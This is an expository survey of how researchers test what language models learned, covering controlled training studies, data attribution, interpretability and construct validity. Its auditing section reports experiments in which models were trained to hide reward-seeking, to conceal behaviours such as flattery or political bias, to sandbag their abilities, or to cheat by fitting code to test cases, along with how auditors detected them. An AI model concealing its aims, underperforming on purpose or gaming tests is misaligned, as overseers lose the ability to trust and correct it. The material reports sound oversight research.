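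Zhao and colleagues conclude that what looks like step-by-step reasoning can be a reproduction of patterns in the training data. They also report scores of 0% on tests with an operation missing from training. We can learn little from these scores, because no learner could have passed without having seen what the operation did. The model was also weak on new combinations, but it quickly learned them after further training in which only about 15 examples in 100,000 showed the missing kind.

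Models trained from scratch can sometimes solve new combinations. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and invented arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The model solved all 200 test problems in the new order, while models that had seen no arithmetic solved none. Unlike Zhao's models, Lee's had practised each operation by itself and had seen the arithmetic in four formats, including worked examples and computer code. Either difference might explain why Lee's model succeeded where Zhao's failed, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

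### Learning a rule or learning the tokens

Variety in the training data is a plausible explanation, and Melody Li and Taylor Webb varied it directly in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*. They gave their models three tokens in an ABA or ABB pattern, followed by two new tokens, and the models had to continue the same pattern. For example, if the tokens were words, "cat plum cat, dog pear" should continue with "dog", and "cat plum plum, dog pear" with "pear".

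If every A in the training data is an animal and every B is a fruit, a model can succeed without comparing any words. It can copy the first new word when the third word is an animal, and the second new word when the third word is a fruit. This shortcut also works on ordinary held-out items, but it fails when the test swaps the roles. For example, "plum cat plum, pear dog" should continue with "pear", but the shortcut gives "dog".

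As the first section described, models trained with fully consistent roles and a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed the swapped test, while models with a larger vocabulary passed. All of them scored almost perfectly on ordinary items. The architecture and training method were the same, so the larger vocabulary is the best explanation for why some models learned the rule.

Models learned the rule later when the vocabulary was small, even if every token could play either role. When each model first reached 95% accuracy, Li and Webb intervened on its internal states to estimate how often its answers depended on an abstract representation of the role. The share was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, the share was 95% when there were ten patterns instead of two.

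The models with small vocabularies eventually used the rule if training continued long after their scores had stopped improving. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as long as reaching 95% accuracy. An evaluator who tested that model at both points would have seen similar scores and had no reason to suspect that its method had changed.

### What each stage of training adds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what they learned in pre-training. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating the data for every training stage themselves.

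The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that each took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, and the main measure was whether at least one of 128 attempts succeeded.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made single attempts more reliable but did not increase the share of problems the model could solve in 128 attempts. But when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally, it also improved on problems with up to 20. The largest gain was 42 points. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably produce such gains.

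Zhang, Neubig and Yue point out that studies that found no new ability mostly used mathematics and coding tasks that pre-training had covered well, while studies that found one used tasks that pre-training had hardly covered. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about their own experiments.

Another experiment varied how much of a model's pre-training used a particular story setting. A problem about animals in a zoo, for example, can have the same arithmetic as one about teachers in a school. The models had practised long problems in one setting, but only problems with at most two operations in the other. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. If the second setting had made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, the model did not learn to solve long problems in it. At 1%, it could solve even problems with 20 operations.

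One percent of 10 billion training tokens is about 100 million tokens. So an evaluator who finds that a task makes up only a small share of a training set should not conclude that pre-training contributed little to the skill.

### Teaching one problem and testing further away

Another approach is to teach an existing model some known problems and test how far the learning generalises. The experiments that fine-tuned models on semantic duplicates were a simple version of this. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, taught 64 programming-competition problems to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model. To test it, they wrote or selected related problems at five distances from each original.

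A method that trains a model harder often improves both its memory of the original problems and its performance on new ones. To separate these effects, the researchers compared versions of the model that had learned the originals about equally well. Two of the versions in the table learned through training, and a third model received a solved original problem in its prompt.

| Test problem | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | After reinforcement learning | Solved problem in the prompt |
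|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, in Python | 26% | 61% | 60% | 65% |
| The original, in C++ | 24% | 41% | 54% | 57% |
| The same task in a new story | 29% | 31% | 38% | 63% |
| A different problem of the same type | 24% | 19% | 33% | 17% |
| An unrelated problem | 22% | 22% | 35% | 10% |

The fine-tuned model had learned something closer to the text of the solutions than to the method. When it had to write C++, 17.6% of its programs did not compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. When the problems were set in a new story, it lost almost all of its gain.

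The last row shows how much of a gain comes from general practice. Reinforcement learning raised the score on unrelated problems by 13 points, but on the original tasks retold with new stories by only about 10. The model may therefore have become better at competition problems in general without recognising the tasks it had practised. A later version that solved 80% of the original problems gained 21 points on the retold ones and 15 on the unrelated ones, so it may have started to recognise some of the retold tasks.

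The advantage of reinforcement learning on distant problems is uncertain. With only 64 problems, a score's margin of error can reach 12 points. With 256 originals, and again with a different model, reinforcement learning still did better on the nearest tests, but the methods were about equal on the furthest ones. The model's earlier training is also unknown. The researchers chose recent problems to reduce the risk of contamination, but the base model could already solve about a quarter of them.

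### Estimating which documents mattered

Data attribution tries to answer the causal question for a model that has already been trained. The best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates how an answer would change if the developer had left out one training document. In the form that Sindlinger and colleagues use, the score of document $z$ for answer $q$ is

$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

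$L$ is the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the document, and $\nabla L(q)$ does the same for the answer. If the two gradients point the same way, a change that helps the model predict the document also makes the answer more likely, so the score is positive. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights.

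Suppose a model has only two weights, with a gradient of (2, 0) for the document and (1, 1) for the answer. If $H$ is the identity matrix, meaning the loss curves equally in both directions, the score is 2. If the loss curves four times as sharply for the first weight, the score falls to 0.5, because the rest of the training data constrain that weight more tightly.

For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

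In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they chose 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating $(7-4) \times 7$ or the slope of a line. Ranking all the training documents for even one question would have taken about as much computing as pre-training, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens.

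For 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 7B model's 500 most influential documents. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. A search of the sample found documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents did not rank in the top 500.

The same documents tended to influence the models' answers to different questions of the same mathematical type, which was not true of most factual questions. For questions about slopes, the top 100 documents often included a formula or code for the calculation. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were drawing on procedures they had seen in many documents rather than retrieving stored answers.

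They also considered the opposite explanation, that the models depended on rare documents outside the sample. They thought this unlikely because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant, and because control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents. Their evidence covers easy mathematics and learning from examples of the same kind of problem. It doesn't show that a model could apply a procedure for slopes in another area.

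### Checks on the estimates

Later work has supported the contrast between facts and reasoning. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites a tracing study in which knowledge seemed to depend on something like memorisation and reasoning on something like generalisation. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports training experiments in which models that first trained on abstract data generated by simple procedures then learned faster and did better on language, code and informal mathematics. This shows that procedures can help, but it can't confirm that Cohere's models used the documents that Ruis and colleagues found.

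Influence functions did less well when Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the method could find sentences that a model had probably learned from. They selected facts and grammatical patterns that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not, then looked at the ten highest-ranked sentences for each. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", only 30% did, while a keyword search found them perfectly. For facts, at most 35% of the sentences contained both names.

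Some of these apparent misses may have been real influences. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn when to use "himself", and sentences that name only Paris could help it answer questions about France. But the method also favoured very short fragments, such as a place and a date, because of how it adjusted scores for length.

These results weaken one part of the argument by Ruis and colleagues. If influence functions often miss the sentences that state a fact, then failing to find an answer in the top 500 documents is not strong evidence that the model didn't use it. The finding that the same documents matter across many slope questions is more secure, because random errors in the scores would tend to hide such a pattern.

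Lee and colleagues tested a newer method, MAGIC, which follows the effect of each block of training text through every later update of the weights. They compared its predictions with what happened when they removed blocks and retrained. Over a full training run, the correlation was only about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 training steps, it was between 0.86 and 0.99 for their larger model. They could therefore trace which text mattered during a short stretch of training, but not over the whole run.

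The researchers also deleted whole types of data from a later part of training. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. Deleting simple sums reduced the score to 126, and deleting computer code made little difference. But the worked examples had the same layout as the test, so the drop to zero may be due as much to losing the familiar format as to losing the arithmetic. Giving the test in a second layout would help to separate the two effects.

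### The same data can produce different models

A causal claim about training data also has to allow for chance. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many models on the same 200,000 strings of brackets. Some learned to check whether the brackets nest properly, and others only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string "())(" has equal numbers of each but does not nest properly, so it distinguishes the two rules. In a harder setting, *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) found that only one of three runs learned the task's rule, even with 65,536 training examples. Someone who removed a document and retrained only once could easily mistake this kind of variation for the document's effect.

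*f-INE* (2025) reports that attribution scores are also inconsistent between training runs that differ only in their random choices. In Lee's experiments, the rankings of individual blocks in different runs had a correlation of at most 0.09. The scores for whole types of data were much more stable, so worked examples stood out in every run, though not always the same ones. Attribution for reinforcement learning seems even more fragile. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), one measure of how well the scores picked out relevant training attempts fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, when the only change was to draw new outputs from the same trained model.

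In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead ask how a document affects the whole range of models that training could produce. This suits a developer who is choosing data for the next model. *MAGIC* (2025), which introduced the method Lee's group used, holds the random choices fixed, which suits an evaluator who wants to know why one particular model gave an answer. The two questions can have different answers, so a report should specify which one it addresses and how many training runs it used.

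### From small models to large ones

The main objection to controlled experiments is that their models are small and their data artificial. A small model's failure to combine two operations on letters is weak evidence about current systems. An evaluator also can't assume that a larger model would learn the rule more easily. When Li and Webb used 50 tokens, a model with about half a million parameters relied on the rule 96% of the time as soon as it could do the task. A model 160 times larger did not rely on the rule at all when it reached that point, and seems to have had enough capacity to succeed with token statistics first.

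Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and again when they fine-tuned existing models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models did the same artificial task, so the results are better evidence that the patterns hold across model sizes than that they hold for ordinary language.

Researchers can reply that only these designs control what a model has seen. If a model trained on the internet shows a skill after reinforcement learning, it may have had the skill already. Zhang, Neubig and Yue could rule this out because they had generated every training example. The reply is strong when the claim is that a certain kind of data can produce a skill, or that a model can't acquire the skill without that data under stated conditions. It is much weaker when the claim is about how a frontier model acquired a particular skill, because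 the model's training included far more ways to acquire it. The reply applies fully only to training from scratch, since attribution and the tests at increasing distances both start with a model that has already been trained.

With an open-data model such as Olmo 3, researchers could repeat only the short second stage of training several times, with and without the extra mathematics. This would take far less compute than training from the beginning, and it would test a claim from the small experiments on a model that people actually use.

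## Examining the model's internals

Repeating a stage of training can show which data produced a skill, but not how the trained model gets its answers. As with the two adding programs, the model's method determines its answers on untested inputs, so researchers who found that method in the weights and activations could predict some of those answers in advance. Researchers have come closest to a complete account of how a model works in very small networks.

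### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 and 50 give 37. The network was a one-layer transformer, a type of network also used in today's language models. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but kept failing on the other pairs for thousands of passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

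The clue to the network's method was a regular pattern in its activations, which rose and fell in waves as an input number went from 0 to 112. Most of these waves had one of just five frequencies. This suggested that the network treats numbers as angles, like hours on a clock face with 113 hours, where going past the top subtracts 113 automatically. Nanda and colleagues worked out the following algorithm for inputs $a$ and $b$:

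1. Turn each number into an angle, $wa$ and $wb$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and compute the sines and cosines.
2. Combine them with the school identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching one for sines.
3. For every possible answer $c$, compute $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right remainder. With 100, 50 and 37, for example, $a+b-c$ is 113, which is a whole number of turns.
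4. Do this for $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, add up the results and choose the $c$ with the highest total.

With only one frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. A wrong answer that scores well on one frequency usually does badly on the others, so adding the scores from five frequencies widens the gap.

A pattern that fits the activations could be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers changed the network to test whether it used the algorithm. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons, the units that do much of its calculation, with formulas from the algorithm. Accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss a lot, and keeping only those five reduced it by 70%.

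Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers detect progress that test scores didn't show. At each point in training, they measured how well the network would do if it used only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve thousands of passes before the ordinary test score did. The network was already building the general method, and its test score rose suddenly later, as it lost its memorised answers. An evaluator who tested it after 9,000 passes would have seen it only fail on new pairs. Scores can also miss a change of method that happens after they level off, as with Li and Webb's models, which took up an abstract rule long after their scores had stopped improving.

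This case shows that researchers can find the method a network uses and check it. They didn't need the method to find out whether this network could add, because a computer can quickly test all 12,769 pairs. Language models have far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so an evaluator who knew a language model's method could learn something that tests had not shown.

### From a proposed method to a prediction

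For language models, the procedure has four steps. Suppose a model is given an item's price and has to say whether it is between 3 and 8 dollars.

1. Propose an algorithm. The model might check whether the price is above the lower limit, check whether it is below the upper limit, and answer yes if both checks pass.
2. Locate its variables, which here means finding where in the activations the model stores the result of each check.
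3. Intervene, by changing a stored result and seeing whether the answer changes as the algorithm requires.
4. Predict. Choose new inputs, write down which ones the model will get wrong, and only then look at the results.

Researchers usually intervene by copying activations from one run of the model into another, which is called an interchange intervention. Suppose the price in the first run is 5 dollars and the right answer is yes. In a second run with the same limits, the price is 12 dollars, so the upper check fails. Copying only the result of that check into the first run should change the answer to no, although the question still gives a price of 5 dollars. In a third run, the limits are 10 and 20 dollars and the price is 15. Copying the result of this run's upper check into the first run should change nothing, because the check passes in both runs. Interchange intervention accuracy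 is the share of swaps that turn out as the algorithm predicts.

A model rarely stores a result in one convenient number, so researchers look for a direction, or a few directions, in a long list of activations. If $r$ is the list and the rows of $Q$ are the directions, the swap is

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}.$$

Suppose each run has only two activations, (3, 1) in the first and (1, 5) in the second, and the model stores the check along the diagonal where both are equal. The first list splits into (2, 2) along the diagonal and (1, −1) across it, and the second has (3, 3) along the diagonal. The swap keeps (1, −1) and replaces (2, 2) with (3, 3), giving (4, 2). A computer finds $Q$ by trying to make as many swaps as possible succeed, so a high success rate on the pairs used to find $Q$ proves little. The experimenter should measure the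 success rate on new pairs.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) took the procedure as far as the fourth step, mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They used algorithms that earlier researchers had proposed and checked. The five tasks were answering the price question, working out who receives something in a sentence, recalling facts, answering MMLU's general-knowledge questions, and following an instruction.

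Huang and colleagues changed each task in two ways that left the problem the same, for instance by using lira signs, adding typing errors or putting the names in another language. The changes lowered the model's accuracy, in one case from 98% to 71%. They tried to tell which of the model's answers were wrong without checking them against the correct answers.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, takes a stored variable from the run on a new question, such as the result of the upper check. It copies this variable into runs on several familiar questions that the model has answered correctly. If the model computed the variable in its usual way, the variable should have the effect that the algorithm predicts in all of these runs. If it often doesn't, the model has probably departed from its usual method, and its answer is more likely to be wrong. With $k$ familiar questions, the score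 is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer after swap } i = \text{answer the algorithm predicts}],$$

so if 18 of 20 swaps succeed, the score is 0.9.

A quicker method, value probing, avoids the repeated runs. It uses a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information from activations. Here the probe is trained on familiar questions to read the value of the variable, for example whether the check passed or failed. If the probe's output on a new question doesn't clearly favour one value, value probing predicts that the model's answer is wrong.

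Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two older ones. One uses the probability the model gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, using activations at the last token of the question, whether or not those activations play any part in the algorithm. They measured each method by its AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The table shows one changed version of each task.

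| Task and change | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price question, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who receives something, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

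Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. It had no such lead on the unchanged tasks, where the ordinary probe scored 0.96 on the price question and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. Many activations correlate with correct answers on familiar questions, but few still do after the setting changes, and those few tend to be the ones the model uses to solve the task. Value probing was much less reliable, scoring 0.61 on the names in another language.

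The advantage was largest where researchers understood the algorithm well. On MMLU, the proposed algorithm could describe only a small part of how the model answers, because questions about law and algebra have little in common except the multiple-choice format. Successful swaps didn't guarantee good predictions. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but didn't help to predict mistakes, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

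Counterfactual simulation also needs the activations from the new question, so an evaluator has to run the model on that question first. The method can flag doubtful answers one at a time, which would be useful to the school, but it does not predict how the model will handle a kind of problem it has never been given.

### Signs that predict a rule without causing it

The bracket experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tested such forecasts on 270 small transformers, which could learn either to count brackets or to check that they nest. All of them scored at least 99% on ordinary held-out strings, where the two rules always agree. On 1,000 new strings where the rules disagree, such as "())(", most models clearly followed one rule or the other.

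To predict which models would follow the nesting rule on new strings, the experimenters used only how each model's attention heads behaved on ordinary strings. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that set how much each earlier token contributes to the current step. A badly nested string has at least one point where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, like the third bracket of "())(". Some models had a head that gave such points consistently more weight than the rest of the string, or consistently less. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

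The presence of these heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, but most of them made the model worse at following it. The experimenters tested the heads' effect by forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly. Models with heads that always favoured the nesting errors became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected if the heads find the errors and the model uses them to reject the string. But most of the heads were of another type, whose preference depended on how the string ended, and models with these heads became better at rejecting badly nested strings.

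A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "the dogs that can bark will wait", a model that uses the sentence's structure moves "will" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "can the dogs that bark will wait". As in the first experiment, an attention pattern on ordinary sentences predicted which rule a model would follow but wasn't the cause, since removing the pattern left the models' behaviour essentially unchanged.

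Predicting and explaining therefore require different evidence. In the paper's example, red hair predicts how someone will respond to certain painkillers, but dyeing the hair would not change the response. An evaluator who only wants to predict a behaviour can use anything that reliably correlates with it. But someone who claims that a model uses certain attention heads to nest brackets has to show that changing those heads changes the behaviour in the expected direction.

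To show that a sign is reliable, researchers need many comparable models whose behaviour they already know. The experimenters had 270, but nobody has 270 versions of a frontier model. Interventions are more practical for large models because researchers can carry them out on just one. Huang and colleagues were looking for one model's mistakes rather than sorting many models by the rule each had learned, which also helps to explain why they found that activations with a causal role gave the best predictions.

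Interventions on familiar inputs can mislead too. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A few one-layer models classified the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this method on ordinary strings, because it would have scored about 75%, too low to match their accuracy. Even a perfect account of their method on ordinary strings would therefore have produced the wrong forecast. A forecast from internals needs an added assumption, as a forecast from test results does. It must assume that the model will keep using the same method.

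### A competition on olympiad problems

Both studies used simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a competition to test such predictions on hard mathematics. AIMO stands for AI Mathematical Olympiad, an existing contest for models that solve olympiad problems. In the proposed competition, entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a kind of change, such as new names, typing errors or an irrelevant fact, and predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. Such changes can affect even strong models. On one problem, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, but the organisers chose this example to show that large drops occur, so it is weak evidence of how common they are.

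The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the activations at the last token of the problem was right up to 58.37% of the time (reported spread ±7.5 points). A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69.23% (±10.13 points). Guessing would give 50%, so the probe may have been little better than chance.

The private test has 30 problems and at least eight models, or about 240 items. If those items were independent, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, but the margin is wider because many items share a problem. Entrants may use weights, activations, token probabilities or ordinary outputs, so a high winning score would show that someone can predict which solutions are fragile, but not that they need the models' internals to do so.

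The competition's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, gave a deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop date of 11 December. Štefánik and colleagues planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December, but no results seem to have appeared by 5 December.

### Audits with and without internals

Evaluators often don't know which behaviour to look for. In an auditing game, experimenters train a hidden aim or habit into a model and see whether investigators can find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential game in 2025 (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*), training a model to seek reward in ways its developers hadn't intended and to conceal this. Three of the four teams discovered the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and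 Compute. But How Much?*), access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only send the model queries failed. We can't conclude from this that access to the weights made the difference, because the training data may have helped instead, and a single team's failure could be bad luck.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a much larger scale. They gave each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

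With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which made the model continue raw text outside the chat format from varied openings supplied by a second model, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

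Part of the problem was that the investigator failed to use what the tools found. For example, one model cheats by writing code to fit particular test cases. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can label, picked out features in this model about the input and output formats of competitive programming. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator might have followed up the clue. The best black-box tool also had an advantage, because many of the models had learned their behaviour from documents, and having a model continue raw text tends to bring such documents out. Ordinary chat products don't let outsiders prompt a model this way.

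In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had auditors look for models trained to hide their abilities. The auditors failed overall, and although probes did better than black-box methods, they raised false alarms.

Habits implanted in a model may be easier to find in its internals than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied behaviour that nobody had trained in on purpose. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a short function for generating random numbers, with two inputs named "max" and "min". It stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

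The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this test also let it use one of three tools that describe a model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of two other models from OpenAI and Google. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

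Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference from auditing games arises because an implanted habit often shows up in the activations as a topic unrelated to the conversation, which an investigator only has to notice. In natural cases, the cause is already in the prompt, and the investigator has to work out which of many features matters. The experiment did not allow predictors to change activations, because this would come close to running the edit. Its result is therefore evidence against tools that only read activations, not against the interventions Huang and colleagues used. An evaluator who can edit the prompt should do so, since a full investigation costs only a dollar or two.

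Access to internals matters more for some questions than for others. Goyal and colleagues varied how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how large a probe the auditor could train. More queries and larger probes helped more than access to internals when the auditor was measuring the difference in a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. But internals were decisive for catching a developer who reported the response to one query as the response to another. Seeing one hidden layer brought most of the benefit when the auditor was detecting lies by language models. Seeing more layers did not always help when the lies were of a kind missing from the probe's training.

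### How much an explanation covers

Outside tiny networks, most explanations are partial. Even in the addition network, the algorithm accounted for 95% of the variation in the outputs, and an unexplained remainder can contain exceptions, such as the single line that makes an adding program fail on a million pairs. Nanda and colleagues could check for exceptions by testing every pair, but researchers can't test every possible input to a language model. They can still replace a part of the model with the proposed algorithm and measure how much performance remains. A partial explanation may also be good enough for prediction. Huang and colleagues had only partial explanations for three of their five tasks, and counterfactual simulation still did best on several of the changed versions.

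Different networks can also solve the same task by different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings produced different mechanisms even for modular addition, and that one simple design used 11 times as many frequencies as Nanda's network, which used five. The paper proposes that all these networks share a more abstract algorithm. An evaluator who cares about one particular model can study it without settling whether other networks work the same way, but has to repeat the work for the next version.

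A single network may contain several mechanisms too. The researchers who ran the bracket experiments suspect that their models had backup mechanisms that took over on ordinary strings when an intervention disabled one part. If so, a part may matter on unfamiliar inputs even though removing it changes nothing on familiar ones.

The most serious practical difficulty is scale. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work, though it covered only one layer and one task. Automated investigators can now do much of this work, but in AuditBench and in the experiment with prompt edits they gained little or nothing from the tools that read activations. Outsiders can't examine the internals of most frontier models.

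Examining internals is therefore most promising for narrow tasks where someone can write down a plausible algorithm in advance and intervene on its parts. Adding up the prices in a homework problem is close to such a task. Helping a pupil who has misunderstood the problem is not narrow enough, so the school will learn more about that by trying the product on real pupils' questions.

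## Judging whether the evidence supports the claim

Readers usually see an evaluation as a conclusion, such as an announcement that a new model can reason, and have to judge whether the tests and experiments behind it support it. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures.

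### Tests without a yardstick

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained that evaluators need construct validity when neither a criterion (an outcome that shows whether the test works) nor a set of tasks fully defines the quality they want to measure. An employer who chooses workers with a wooden-block test can use job performance as the criterion, and needn't care about blocks as long as the scores predict how well people do the job. Someone who cares about the tested tasks themselves can define the full range of tasks and draw a fair sample, as the school did with its homework problems. Evaluators therefore need construct validity to support the claim "it can reason", but not the claim "it solves our pupils' homework".

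In a hypothetical example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with students' career aims or social class. The near-zero correlation with career aims counts against the ambition explanation, because a test of ambition should be related to them.

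The meaning of "anxiety" here comes from the expected relations between anxiety, other qualities and observable behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl call these relations a nomological network. Freiesleben argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) that claims about reasoning in language models need such a network. For example, a theory of reasoning might predict that a model which solves logic puzzles can also find the faulty step in someone else's argument. If it can't, either the puzzles don't measure reasoning or the theory is wrong, and the evaluator has to find out which.

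Evaluators of AI often have no criterion to compare a test against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews tests of properties such as situational awareness, and leaves out this comparison because no accepted measure of these properties exists. A test can still be validated without one. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, and later trusted them more than touch because the readings were more consistent and fitted a wider theory of heat.

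Cronbach and Meehl also say that a test is still a valid measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but a poor one if only the scores rise. The experiments on semantic duplicates used control benchmarks to apply the same check to models.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A benchmark can therefore be valid for one conclusion and not for another.

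### Agreement with the right tests

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes two kinds of evidence that a test needs. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests that measure the same ability by different methods. Discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement with tests of other abilities. A test needs both because scores depend partly on the method, such as the question format, and two tests can agree simply because they share a method.

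In a classic failure, a 1930s test of social intelligence gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. The test had separate parts for memory, comprehension and vocabulary, as did a test of general mental ability. The three social parts had correlations of only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but each correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the matching part of the general test. Remembering names and faces, for instance, had slightly more in common with other memory tasks than with the rest of social intelligence.

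The same check works for language models. Suppose an evaluator gives 50 models a multiple-choice maths test, a maths test with written answers and a multiple-choice history test. If the multiple-choice maths scores correlate more strongly with the history scores than with the written maths scores, the multiple-choice maths test may mostly measure how well models handle multiple choice.

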